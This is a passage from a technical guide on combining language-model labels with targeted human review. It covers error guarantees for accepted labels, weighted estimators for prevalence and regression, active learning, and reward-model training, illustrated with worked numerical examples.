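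| Labels that stand | Comments below the cut | Errors left | Upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 and above | 4,000 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.90 and above | 1,500 | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.70 and above | 500 | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| All | 0 | 7.2% | 9.1% |

Of these cuts, 0.90 meets the 5% target with the fewest human judgments, sending 1,500 comments to people. A finer search would place the cut a little lower and send about 1,290, still more than twice the 600 needed with perfect knowledge. The calibration sample requires another 500 judgments, though some of its comments fall below the cut and don't need a second review. With a total budget of 500 judgments, the platform can't guarantee a 5% error rate.

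Candès and colleagues show that many cuts can be tested on one sample without widening the margin, which is normally necessary because each test is another chance to be wrong. The true error rate can only grow as the cut loosens, so there is a first cut at which it exceeds the target. The method fails only if it accepts that cut, which requires the bound there to be too low, and a 95% bound is too low at most 5% of the time.

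The simple formula is unreliable when errors are few. If a sample of 500 items contains no errors, the formula gives an upper bound of zero, whereas an exact calculation gives about 0.6%. In their main tests on discrete labels, Candès and colleagues therefore used a bound that also holds for small samples.

Those tests used GPT-4o's labels and stated confidence on three sets of texts, with a target of 5%. They compared the method with two fixed cutoffs, which sent a text to an expert when the model's stated uncertainty was at least 10% or 5%. "Saved" is the share of texts that needed no expert.

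| Task | Fixed 10% cut: error / saved | Fixed 5% cut: error / saved | PAC Labels: error / saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Media bias | 3.0% / 18% | 1.1% / 8% | 4.1% / 14% |
| Stance on climate | 10.1% / 63% | 0.8% / 25% | 4.6% / 28% |
| Misinformation | 7.1% / 50% | 0.1% / 3% | 3.8% / 18% |

Each error given for PAC Labels is the level that 95% of 1,000 runs stayed within. With the fixed 10% cut, the error exceeded the limit on two tasks. The cut did better than PAC Labels on media bias, but a project could not have known that without human labels.

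The savings are modest because they depend on how well the confidence scores separate right labels from wrong ones. On media bias, Candès and colleagues got better scores by training a program to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article and to produce a new uncertainty score. This raised the share saved to 42%, compared with 14% for GPT-4o alone and 8% for Claude alone.

### Guarantees for model judges

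*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies the same idea to models that judge which of two answers is better. The method limits the error rate among the model judgments it accepts, so the denominator in step 2 is the number of calibration items above the cut. It uses an exact binomial bound and, like PAC Labels, tests cuts from the highest confidence down, stopping at the first one that fails.

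This makes the most confident items decisive. To show with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, the first test needs at least 22 items, all labeled correctly. If the model's most confident judgments are unusually bad, the procedure stops at the first test and keeps none of them.

Jung and colleagues used three models as judges, from cheapest to most expensive: Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A case moves on when the judge's confidence is too low. To measure confidence, they prompted each model several times with examples of different people's preferences and averaged the probabilities. On one benchmark, this reduced GPT-4's expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095.

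Each experiment used 500 human judgments for calibration and was repeated 1,000 times with different random splits. For summaries, the target was 90% agreement with people, and the chosen settings were supposed to meet it in at least 90% of runs.

| How the cut was set | Judgments kept | Runs that met the target |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, fixed cut at 0.90 | 90% | 42% |
| GPT-4, estimated error within target, no margin | 58% | 48% |
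| Three judges, upper bound within target | 56% | 91% |

Without a margin, the method failed in about half of the runs, as expected when an estimate is about as likely to be too low as too high. The comparison changes the set of judges as well as the margin, so it does not show how much the margin alone reduces coverage.

In a separate test on chatbot answers, human annotators agreed less often on the cases the models left undecided (82%) than on those the models decided (90%). A single human judgment is therefore less likely to settle the cases that reach people.

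Later methods build on this approach. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining, and so keeps more verdicts. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) offers a weaker guarantee. It compares each label's uncertainty with that of known mistakes in the calibration set, and controls the error rate among accepted labels only on average over repeated runs. A project usually has only one run, and the error rate in that run can exceed the target.

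### Routing among two models and people

HyPAC, the method of Zeng and colleagues, adds a slower reasoning model between the fast model and people. The fast model labels the items with low uncertainty, the reasoning model labels those in between, and people label the rest. To set the two uncertainty thresholds, HyPAC estimates the error rate for every pair of thresholds on a grid, keeps the pairs whose upper bound on that rate meets the target, and chooses the cheapest.

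To save labels, people judge each calibration item only with a known probability *p*, and each error they find counts as 1/*p* errors. Zeng and colleagues set *p* to 0.9, so most of the calibration set still needed human labels. They prove that the chosen pair meets the target with the stated confidence and has the lowest expected cost of all pairs that pass the same test.

The first proof assumes that the reasoning model is at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of uncertainty. Otherwise, sending more items to the fast model could reduce the error rate, and the argument for not needing a wider margin would fail. The assumption is most doubtful when the two models have similar accuracy, as on the general-knowledge benchmark, where the reasoning model was right 81.6% of the time and the fast one 79.8%.

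On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, HyPAC reduced the cost by 78.5% compared with having people answer every problem. Its average error was 4.0%, within the 5% target. The saving was 70.9% with only the fast model and people, and 67.2% with only the reasoning model and people. On the general-knowledge benchmark, adding the reasoning model to the fast model and people raised the saving only from 49.0% to 49.4%.

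The 78.5% saving covers only the 200 test problems. People also answered about 270 of the 300 calibration problems, and including these reduces the saving on the full set of 500 to about 37%. In a pool of 10,000, the same number of calibration answers would reduce the saving only slightly.

Second, Zeng and colleagues price a human answer at 32,768 tokens, the longest answer they allow a model to write, rather than at a person's wage. That is about 0.2 yuan, or roughly 3 US cents, at the price they quote for a 32-billion-parameter model. A person who can solve competition mathematics costs far more. At realistic wages, the models would account for almost none of the total cost, and the saving would be close to the share of problems that no person had to answer.

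The version of CoAnnotating that missed the 5% target in Zeng and colleagues' comparison chooses the cheapest cuts whose average error on the calibration set is within the target, with no margin. It does not use the original study's seven prompt types, so its failure is evidence against choosing cuts without a margin, but little evidence about whether disagreement among prompts is a useful signal. HyPAC also occasionally exceeded the target when it used the simple bound given above, which is only approximate in small samples.

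### What a guarantee covers

All these guarantees assume that the human labels are correct. Suppose the platform accepts labels at 0.90 and above and its staff mislabel 10% of the 1,500 comments they review. The finished dataset then contains 320 errors by the model and 150 by the staff, so its error rate is 4.7% instead of 3.2%.

These guarantees also limit only the average error rate. A 5% limit allows 500 wrong labels among the platform's 10,000 comments. The guarantee would still hold if 300 of those errors fell among 500 comments in one dialect, which would give that group an error rate of 60% and the other 9,500 comments a rate of 2.1%.

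Errors cluster like this in practice. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini decided whether each change in a cancer patient's drugs began a new line of treatment. Its answers differed from the clinicians' on 56 of 780 changes (7%), but on 19 of 68 changes that involved a transplant (28%). The right answer often depended on why the patient had the transplant, which the records frequently did not state.

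Their remedy is to estimate the error rate separately for each kind of change, using the clinicians' decisions so far:

chance of error = (calls overturned + 4 × prior) / (calls reviewed + 4)

The prior comes from how consistently clinicians decide changes of that kind. If the prior is 0.2 and clinicians have overturned one of ten calls, the estimate is 1.8 / 14, or 13%. In simulations with 100 patients at a time, the share of patients with an unreviewed error fell to 5% after clinicians had reviewed 45% of patients. Reaching the same level required reviewing 62% when patients were chosen by the model's stated confidence, and 82% when they were chosen at random. The method directs reviews to the groups where the model does badly, though it gives no guarantee.

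A separate guarantee for each group requires a separate calibration sample, with at least 59 comments per group for a 5% limit. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) sets a cutoff for each known type of data in this way and uses a more cautious one for inputs that match no known type.

Drift also limits these methods. The PAC Labels guarantee covers only one fixed pool, and the other two methods assume that new data resemble the calibration set. Suppose the platform keeps its cut of 0.90 next month, when 4% of comments contain a new insult that the model wrongly labels "0" with a probability of 0.99. The error rate rises from 3.2% to about 7.1%, but the share of comments below the cut hardly changes, so the platform would not notice the problem from the size of its review queue.

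Tests of drift have had milder results. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one set of chatbots and tested on answers from another, and still met the target in more than 90% of runs. Zeng and colleagues calibrated on ordinary photographs and tested on artificially brightened ones. The error rate stayed below 5%, while the saving fell from 41% at the mildest setting to 21% at the strongest. Brightening evidently pushed more photographs past the uncertainty cutoffs, so they went to people. But if the model confidently misread a new insult, that example would not go to people.

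Random checks above the cut can catch such errors. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, turn these checks into a rule that keeps adjusting the cut and assumes nothing about the data. People review everything below the cut and a random share *γ* of the labels above it. The target *α* is the share of the model's errors that may escape review, and *η* sets the size of each adjustment:

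- If a random check finds an error above the cut, the cut rises by *η*(1 − *γ* − *α*) / *γ*.
- If a review finds an error below the cut, the cut falls by *ηα*.
- Correct labels leave it unchanged.

With the invented settings *α* = 0.2, *γ* = 0.1 and *η* = 0.02, an error above the cut raises the cut by 0.14, and an error below it lowers the cut by 0.004. Several confident errors in a row therefore raise the cut quickly, and more labels go to people.

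The expected share of errors that are missed differs from *α* by at most (1/*η* + 1/*γ*) divided by the expected number of errors. With 720 errors, these settings guarantee only that the share lies between about 12% and 28%. A variant that limits wrong accepted labels as a share of all decisions has a tighter bound when errors are rare. With a 5% target and the same *γ* and *η*, it guarantees an expected rate of at most 5.6% over 10,000 comments.

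Gibbs and colleagues tested their methods on four labelling tasks, including media bias and climate stance, and the share of errors that went undetected generally stayed close to the target. With the method that saved the most reviews, that share was somewhat above the target on one set of images.

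## Estimating a quantity from partly human labels

When the goal is to estimate a single number, such as a prevalence, a regression coefficient or a model's score, human labels are more useful for measuring the net effect of the language model's labeling errors than for correcting those errors one at a time.

### Why judging only uncertain comments gives the wrong number

Suppose the platform wants to know what share of its 10,000 comments break the policy. The annotator model labels 1,000 of them "1". It is wrong about 260 of these and misses 460 other violations, so the true number is 1,200, or 12%. In the least certain band it labels 250 of the 500 comments "1", wrongly in 90 cases, and misses 110 violations. (These numbers are invented.)

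After the staff have judged that band, the platform could calculate the prevalence in three ways, all of them wrong:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---:|
| Share of violations among the judged comments (270 of 500) | 54.0% |
| Model's count, with human labels replacing the model's in the judged band (1,020 of 10,000) | 10.2% |
| Model's 10%, plus the net share of misses in the judged band (20 of 500) | 14.0% |
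| True prevalence | 12.0% |

The first calculation assumes that the judged comments are typical of the pool. The second assumes that misses and false alarms cancel among the other 9,500 comments, but the model has 350 misses and 170 false alarms there. The third assumes that the model's net error is the same throughout the pool. All the human labels in this example are correct, so the bias comes entirely from the choice of comments.

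### The weighted estimator

Known inclusion probabilities remove this bias, as long as none of them is zero. Zrnic and Candès estimate the prevalence as:

(1/*N*) Σ [*f*<sub>i</sub> + (*y*<sub>i</sub> − *f*<sub>i</sub>) × *ξ*<sub>i</sub> / *π*<sub>i</sub>]

The sum runs over all *N* comments in the pool.

- *f*<sub>i</sub> is the model's label, 1 or 0. The average of these labels alone is the model's own estimate, 10%.
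- *y*<sub>i</sub> − *f*<sub>i</sub> is the human label minus the model's. It is +1 for a missed violation, −1 for a false alarm and 0 for a right label.
- *ξ*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if a person judged the comment and 0 otherwise, so an unjudged comment contributes only its model label.
- *π*<sub>i</sub> is the inclusion probability. Dividing by it makes a comment with a 1 in 20 chance of selection stand for 20 comments.

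The estimate is unbiased because *ξ*<sub>i</sub> equals 1 with probability *π*<sub>i</sub>, so *ξ*<sub>i</sub> / *π*<sub>i</sub> averages 1. Each term in brackets therefore averages *f*<sub>i</sub> + (*y*<sub>i</sub> − *f*<sub>i</sub>), which is the human label, however bad the model is. The argument fails for the margin rule because 9,500 comments have an inclusion probability of zero, and no weight can correct for the model's errors on them.

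When every comment has the same inclusion probability, the method is called *prediction-powered inference*. Zrnic and Candès call the version with unequal probabilities *active inference*.

If the platform selects comments in rounds, the estimate stays unbiased as long as the platform sets each comment's inclusion probability using only earlier judgments and records that probability at the time of the draw.

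### Where the queries should go

The variance of the estimate is:

(1/*N*) × (Var(*y*) + average of (*y* − *f*)² × (1/*π* − 1))

The first part matters only if the pool is a sample, for example if the platform uses this month's comments to learn about its comments in general. The second part is the variance of the corrected count given earlier, rescaled from a count to a share. The platform should choose inclusion probabilities that make this part small.

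A small increase in a comment's chance of selection, *π*, reduces the variance in proportion to the comment's expected squared error divided by *π*². If this reduction were larger for some comments than for others, the platform could lower the variance by shifting some of the chance of selection to them. The best allocation therefore makes the reduction equal for all comments, which requires *π* to be proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. With yes/no labels, the squared error is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its expected value is the chance that the label is wrong. The platform's least certain band has 20 times the error rate of its top band, so its comments should be √20, or about 4.5, times as likely to be sent to a person.

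The table applies this rule to 500 queries, using the true error rates. The last three columns show one plausible outcome.

| Top-label probability | *π* | Expected queries | Weight (1/*π*) | Misses found | False alarms found | Change to the count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 and above | 3.0% | 183 | 32.8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 6.1% | 153 | 16.4 | 9 | 3 | +98 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 9.6% | 96 | 10.4 | 14 | 5 | +93 |
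| 0.50 to 0.70 | 13.6% | 68 | 7.3 | 15 | 12 | +22 |

Adding these changes to the model's 1,000 gives about 1,214 violations, or 12.1%. The standard error is about 1.0 percentage point, so the 95% interval runs from 10.1% to 14.1%. Uniform sampling would give a standard error of 1.2 points, and using 500 random human labels with no model labels would give 1.4.

Researchers often express such gains as an *effective sample size*, the number of labels a simpler method would need for the same precision. Here, the 500 judgments give the same precision as about 670 uniformly sampled judgments with the model, or about 950 without it.

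This allocation is poor for cleaning the dataset. It corrects about 62 wrong labels, while 500 margin queries correct 200. A project that needs both a clean dataset and an estimate has to divide its budget between them.

If the platform draws each comment independently, the number of judgments will vary, usually between about 460 and 540. To get exactly 500, it can draw 183, 153, 96 and 68 comments at random from the four bands. Either way, the staff must judge every comment drawn. If they skip the hard ones, the true inclusion probabilities will no longer match the recorded ones, and the estimate will be biased again.

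### When the probabilities mislead the sampling

In practice the platform has to rely on the error rates that the model's probabilities imply. The next table adds other rules to the earlier comparison of uniform and square-root sampling, again with 500 expected queries.

| Inclusion probability | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Same for every comment | 1.17 |
| Proportional to the square root of the true error rate | 1.00 |
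| Proportional to the square root of the implied error rate | 1.05 |
| Proportional to the implied error rate | 1.79 |
| Halfway between the fourth rule and the first | 1.03 |

The fourth rule is much worse than uniform sampling. It gives comments in the overconfident top band a 0.45% chance of selection, so each error that people find there moves the count by 222. Even with perfect calibration, making *π* proportional to the error rate would only match uniform sampling, because the large weights on confident errors would cancel the gains elsewhere. Taking the square root of the error rate makes targeted sampling better than uniform sampling. Zrnic and Candès's practical rule for yes/no labels omits the square root and samples in proportion to the implied error rate.

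They do recommend blending it with uniform sampling:

*π* = (1 − *τ*) × targeted probability + *τ* × uniform probability

A project with old labelled data can choose the *τ* that gives the lowest estimated variance. Zrnic and Candès use *τ* = 0.5 when working in rounds. In the table, that setting removes nearly all the damage the fourth rule causes.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* blends the two by multiplication:

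*π* ∝ (targeted probability)<sup>1 − *ρ*</sup> × (uniform probability)<sup>*ρ*</sup>

The method uses a first batch of human labels, which counts towards the budget, to estimate the model's squared errors, then chooses the *ρ* with the lowest estimated variance. It also allows for mistakes in those error estimates, and a larger allowance moves the sampling closer to uniform. In tests with GPT-4o's labels for political bias, politeness and misinformation, sampling in proportion to 1 minus the stated confidence often gave wide intervals. The blended rule was essentially never worse than either that rule or uniform sampling.

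The paper attributes the wide intervals to overconfidence, but the missing square root probably contributed. Because the uniform probability is a constant, setting *ρ* to 0.5 produces exactly the square-root rule, so part of the improvement may come from restoring the square root.

In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) learn the whole curve that turns uncertainty into inclusion probability. They require the curve to be smooth so that a few bad uncertainty scores cannot produce extreme weights. In a test on chest X-rays, the effective sample size was nearly three times the number of human labels, and higher than with uniform or proportional sampling. A small project may prefer the half-and-half blend, which needs no fitting.

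### Regression coefficients, odds ratios and scores

Labeling errors that vary with the explanatory variable can bias a regression. Suppose the platform asks whether comments in one dialect break the policy more often than other comments. If the model wrongly flags comments in that dialect more often, as Törnberg's results suggest it might, its labels will show a difference even if none exists.

For linear regression, the correction replaces every label with the bracketed term from the weighted estimator and then fits the regression to the whole pool. A missed violation with an inclusion probability of 3.05% becomes 32.8, and a false alarm with the same probability becomes −31.8. Rounding or capping these values would bring back the bias, even though they look strange for a yes/no outcome.

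For the slope in a regression with one explanatory variable, the best inclusion probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, multiplied by the variable's distance from its average. If the variable indicates whether a comment is in the dialect, and 10% of comments are, that distance is 0.9 for comments in the dialect and 0.1 for the others. At the same chance of error, a comment in the dialect should therefore be nine times as likely to be sent to a person, and each group receives half the queries.

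Odds ratios need a similar adjustment. Ma and Candès show that treating an odds ratio as two separate prevalence problems can waste labels, because a small group may get too few. If two groups have the same prevalence and error rates but one is a quarter the size of the other, each comment in the smaller group should be four times as likely to be selected for human labeling.

The same estimator can score another model. Suppose the platform tests a new moderation model on the pool by counting how often it agrees with the annotator model. In this invented example, the new model makes 800 errors, the annotator model makes 720, and 500 of these are shared. Agreement counts the shared errors as successes, so the two models agree on 94.8% of comments although the new model is right on only 92%.

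To correct this, the platform sets *f* to 1 where the new model agrees with the annotator model, and *y* to 1 where the new model matches the human label. With two possible labels, *f* is wrong exactly where the annotator model is wrong. The platform can therefore reuse the 500 judgments drawn for the prevalence estimate to score the new model, again with a standard error of about 1.0 point, and can score any number of other models in the same way.

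### Confidence-driven inference

Gligorić and colleagues turned these ideas into a method for language model labels, which they call *confidence-driven inference*:

1. The model labels every text, then states in a second prompt how likely its label is to be right.
2. People judge some texts.
3. A small program learns to predict the model's squared error from its stated confidence.
4. People judge more texts, with inclusion probabilities proportional to the square root of the predicted error. The program relearns after every 50 to 100 judgments.
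5. The weighted estimator combines the human and model labels.

Because of step 3, the stated confidence needs to be informative but doesn't need to be calibrated. The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o on five quantities, using about 500 human labels each time. The table below shows the gain in effective sample size over using human labels alone. The last column shows how often 90% intervals computed from GPT-4o's labels alone contained the value from the full human-labelled dataset.

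| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, uniform sampling with model labels | Coverage, model labels alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Odds ratio for stance on global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

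Confidence-driven intervals contained the value in 91% to 97% of runs. Overall agreement with people was a poor guide to the accuracy of an estimate. GPT-4o agreed with people more on stance than on politeness or political bias, but the odds ratio estimated from its stance labels was on the wrong side of 1.

The method also has a safeguard called *power tuning*. It multiplies the model's label by a number *λ* in both places where it appears:

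(1/*N*) Σ [*λf*<sub>i</sub> + (*y*<sub>i</sub> − *λf*<sub>i</sub>) × *ξ*<sub>i</sub> / *π*<sub>i</sub>]

At *λ* = 1 this is the weighted estimator, and at *λ* = 0 it ignores the model's labels. Any fixed value gives an unbiased estimate, so the method uses the one with the lowest estimated variance. For the platform's prevalence under uniform sampling, the best *λ* is 0.74, the share of the model's "1" labels that are right. It lowers the standard error from 1.17 to 1.11 points. With a useless model, *λ* would fall towards zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human labels. The uniform method in the table did not tune *λ*, which helps to explain its negative gains.

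Power tuning doesn't protect against badly chosen inclusion probabilities. Under the fourth rule in the earlier table, each violation that people found in the top band would still carry a weight of 222 at *λ* = 0. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that poor confidence scores could make the estimate worse than one from a plain random sample of human labels.

They tested this risk on the stance task by adding random noise to the confidence scores. The gain was 43% without noise and 41% with the most noise, when the scores barely distinguished right labels from wrong ones. Uniform sampling with model labels had a gain of −3%. The method therefore still worked well with bad scores, but the small drop also suggests that the scores contributed little on this task. Most of the advantage over uniform sampling probably came from power tuning.

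### Does the choice of texts matter for hypothesis tests?

*Large Language Model Hacking*, a much larger study, found little benefit from choosing texts by confidence. It used 18 models to label data for 37 social science tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. The reference answer was whether the difference was significant at the 5% level with all the human labels. Conclusions from the model's labels alone were wrong in about 31% of cases for the most accurate models and about 50% for the smallest.

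The researchers compared three ways to choose texts for people to label:

- at random
- by lowest stated confidence
- by active sampling, which used a learned predictor of the model's errors mixed with 10% uniform sampling

The differences were minimal, and no way of choosing texts was clearly best at avoiding either false positives or missed effects. The results depended instead on how the researchers used the human labels.

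Replacing the model's labels with human ones where available gave false positives in 30% to 38% of the cases with no real difference. With 100 human labels, using those labels alone reduced this to around 10%, and confidence-driven inference reduced it to the intended 5%. But the corrected methods missed or reversed real effects more often than simple replacement did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, discarding the model's labels gave the best balance between the two kinds of error, with an overall error risk of about 20%.

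That last result is surprising because power tuning should make the corrected estimate at least as precise as one that ignores the model's labels. One possible reason is that the inclusion probabilities were poorly chosen, which power tuning can't fix. The study also included models with as few as 1 billion parameters, while Gligorić and colleagues reported their gains for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. And the reference answers came from datasets of up to about 10,000 texts, which can reveal effects too small for any method to detect reliably with 100 human labels.

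In the comparison of sampling methods, the second method selected only the texts with the lowest confidence. All other texts had an inclusion probability of zero, so the correction is not guaranteed to remove bias. The bias may have been hard to see because the hypotheses concerned differences between groups. If selection raises a label's share by similar amounts in both groups, the difference between them stays about the same, but an estimate of the label's prevalence would still be wrong.

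The study also shows why a project should choose its prompt and model before looking at results. By choosing among the models and prompts tested, a researcher could have produced a statistically significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference. Correction makes this harder because every prompt then gives an unbiased estimate, but reporting only the most favourable of many estimates would still be misleading.

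### Using probabilities instead of labels

In the weighted estimator, the platform can set *f* to the label probability of "1" instead of to 1 or 0. A comment with a probability of 0.60 then counts as 0.60 of a violation until a person judges it.

Using label probabilities for *f* instead of hard labels helps whenever it brings *f* closer to the human label *y* on average. With uniform sampling, the variance of the estimated prevalence depends on the average squared difference between *f* and *y*, which is 0.072 for hard labels (the error rate) and 0.059 for label probabilities (the Brier score). The standard error therefore falls from 1.17 to 1.05 points with uniform sampling, and from 1.00 to 0.94 points with the best inclusion probabilities for each version.

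The probabilities don't have to be calibrated for this to work. With two labels, they give a smaller squared error than hard labels as long as the true error rate is more than half the rate the probabilities imply. Overconfident models meet this condition because their true error rate is higher than the implied one.

*Beyond Hard Labels* tested the idea with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on news sentences, possible hate speech and reports of protests. It asked the models to write out a probability for each category instead of reading the probabilities from tokens, so the results are indirect evidence about token-based label probabilities. For each text, it compared the full set of probabilities with the single most probable label from the same reply.

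They tried two kinds of correction. Direct correction uses the model's output as *f*. Learned correction first fits a small regression that predicts the human label from the model's output and the explanatory variables. With both kinds, probabilities did better than hard labels in all nine pairings of model and dataset, reducing the typical error of the regression coefficients by 3.4% to 20.8% with direct correction and by 0.6% to 4.1% with learned correction. Without any human labels, probabilities did better in only five of the nine pairings.

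The results for Qwen3-32B show how much the form of correction matters. The errors are in percentage points, and lower is better.

| Data | Human labels alone | Direct, hard labels | Direct, probabilities | Learned, hard labels | Learned, probabilities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| News sentences | 12.35 | 12.40 | 9.82 | 11.51 | 11.30 |
| Hate speech | 5.23 | 6.25 | 5.62 | 4.81 | 4.78 |
| Protest reports | 5.19 | 5.40 | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.30 |

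Direct correction with hard labels did worse than using human labels alone on all three datasets. It gives the model's output full weight, as the weighted estimator does with *λ* = 1. Learned correction did better than human labels alone in every case, because the fitted regression can give the model's output less weight. Using probabilities in the learned correction reduced the number of human labels needed by roughly 6% to 12% on the news and protest data at small labeling budgets, and by less on hate speech.

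On the protest reports, the uncorrected labels of all three models gave smaller errors than any corrected version. Their bias was small, so correcting it with 450 human labels added more error from noise than it removed from bias. On the news sentences, Qwen3-32B's uncorrected probabilities had an error of 16.80, much larger than the 12.35 from human labels alone. Researchers can't know in advance whether a model's uncorrected output will be accurate enough, and without a random sample of human labels they would have no reason to trust one of these results more than the other.

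## Choosing human judgments for training classifiers and reward models

A human label for a training example can change how the trained model treats similar examples, so the best examples for humans to judge are often not the ones the annotator model is least sure about.

### The model in training has its own doubts

A human judgment helps most where the annotator model is probably wrong and the correction would improve the classifier being trained. Suppose the platform uses its 10,000 labelled comments to train a small classifier that will replace the annotator model. The annotator model gives a sarcastic comment a top-label probability of 0.52, but if the small classifier can't detect sarcasm at all, a human label for that comment will hardly improve it. The classifier may also be uncertain about comments that contain a new slang word. If the annotator model labels those comments correctly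 with a top-label probability of 0.99, it can supply the labels the classifier needs.

Even the classifier's own uncertainty can mislead. A probability near 0.5 may mean that a comment is ambiguous, or that the training data so far leave its label open. More labels help only if the training data are the problem. *BALD*, a rule that *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) applies to pairs of answers, scores each example by how much its label should reveal about the parameters of the model in training. A project can approximate this by training several versions of the model:

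information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

In an invented example, two versions of a classifier both give comment G a probability of 0.50. For comment H, one gives 0.95 and the other gives 0.05. The average probability is 0.50 for both comments, so uncertainty sampling ranks them equally. BALD scores G at 1 − 1 = 0 bits and H at 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, so people would judge H first.

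Outliers are another problem. A classifier's predictions are often uncertain for garbled text or comments in a language it has rarely seen, but labelling such comments does little to help it classify the rest of the pool. Wang (2024), in *Active Learning for NLP with Large Language Models*, warns that choosing by informativeness alone can select outliers. One remedy is to spread the queries over different kinds of text. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Still Wins over LLM*, ranked unlabelled texts by their average similarity to the texts already chosen and picked from the ranking at even intervals, so each batch contained both similar and dissimilar texts.

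A training set chosen for one model may also work badly for another. If a classifier that counts words selects the examples, many will be comments that quote or negate an insult. A later model that understands context may already handle these correctly, and its training set would have too few ordinary comments. Romberg and colleagues list the reasons practitioners gave when active learning had worked less well than they hoped, and 15% named this dependence on the model. They also cite research showing that a set-up chosen in advance can do worse than random choice. A platform that expects to change its classifier should draw a large part of its training set at random, since a random sample isn't tailored to any model.

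### Mixing human and model labels

Wang trained a small classifier, DistilRoBERTa, on a mixture of human and model labels. GPT-3.5 labelled each selected text three times, and the human label replaced its answer whenever the three labels were not all the same. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after 500 queries, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Choice of texts | Human labels | Mixed labels |
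|---|---|---:|---:|
| News topics | Smallest margin | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| News topics | Random | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Film reviews | Smallest margin | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Film reviews | Random | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Question types | Smallest margin | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Question types | Random | 0.82 | 0.75 |

On the question-type dataset, the margin rule added 12 points with human labels but nothing with a mix of human and GPT-3.5 labels. Wang suggests that GPT-3.5's low accuracy on this dataset explains the drop. The margin rule may have lowered that accuracy further by selecting questions that GPT-3.5 was also likely to get wrong. When GPT-3.5 gave the same wrong answer three times, no human label replaced it. Wang suggests checking a random sample of the consistent labels, at extra cost.

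Lu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model, on specialist tasks in biomedicine, law and education. T5-base outperformed GPT-3.5 after training on a small number of expert labels, and came close to GPT-4 after several hundred. Current language models are much stronger, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

The study's results on selection rules may be less dated. Uncertainty sampling did best on two of the four datasets, a rule that favoured diversity did best on another, and random choice did best on the fourth. Uncertainty sampling helped with unfair contract terms, where about 90% of the test examples belonged to the class "None". Until the twentieth round, after about 320 labels, every version of T5-base classified every example as "None". The versions trained on uncertain examples then learned the other classes fastest.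 This fits Lewis and Gale's original argument that random samples contain too few examples of rare classes.

The case for selection is no stronger with current models, since it did not reliably beat random choice in the TikTok study.

Practitioners are more positive about active learning. In Romberg and colleagues' survey, which ended in January 2025, 63 of the 144 respondents had used it. The share among all language researchers is probably lower, because Romberg and colleagues invited about 600 people who had published on active learning. Respondents called 91% of the 33 recent projects successful but considered active learning effective in only 67%, and for 28 of the 33 they said they would use it again. These are opinions, and few projects can compare their result with what random choice would have produced. Among respondents who had not used active learning, 49% said they lacked the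 expertise and 12% said its benefit was hard to estimate in advance.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

Developers also use human judgments to train language models to give better answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in four steps:

1. People rank different answers from a language model by some criterion.
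2. If several people ranked the same answers, the project combines their rankings.
3. The project uses the rankings to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

People usually compare two answers at a time. If the reward model gives answers P and Q the scores *r*<sub>P</sub> and *r*<sub>Q</sub>, the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers P is:

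P(P beats Q) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>P</sub> − *r*<sub>Q</sub>)</sup>)

Training minimises the log loss, as temperature scaling usually does. Suppose the reward model scores P at 1.2 and Q at 0.2, which gives P a probability of 0.73. If the person chooses P, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and training changes the scores little. If the person chooses Q, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient on the scores is 2.7 times as large. A confident wrong label has a large effect on a reward model that had ranked the pair correctly.

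*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It uses the same loss, but an answer's score depends on how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

score = *β* × ln(probability now / probability before training)

The setting *β* controls how closely the trained model stays to the original one.

### Reading a judge's preference in both orders

A language model can compare most of the pairs, and people can judge the rest. The prompt labels the two answers "A" and "B" and asks for the letter of the better one. The project rescales the log-probabilities of the two letters as it would for any pair of labels.

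Judges often favour one position whatever the answers contain. As with label codes, the remedy is to run each pair in both orders and average the log-odds. The numbers here are invented:

| Order | Probability of the answer shown first | Probability that P is better | Log-odds for P |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P, then Q | 0.80 | 0.80 | +1.39 |
| Q, then P | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| Average of the log-odds | | 0.62 | +0.49 |

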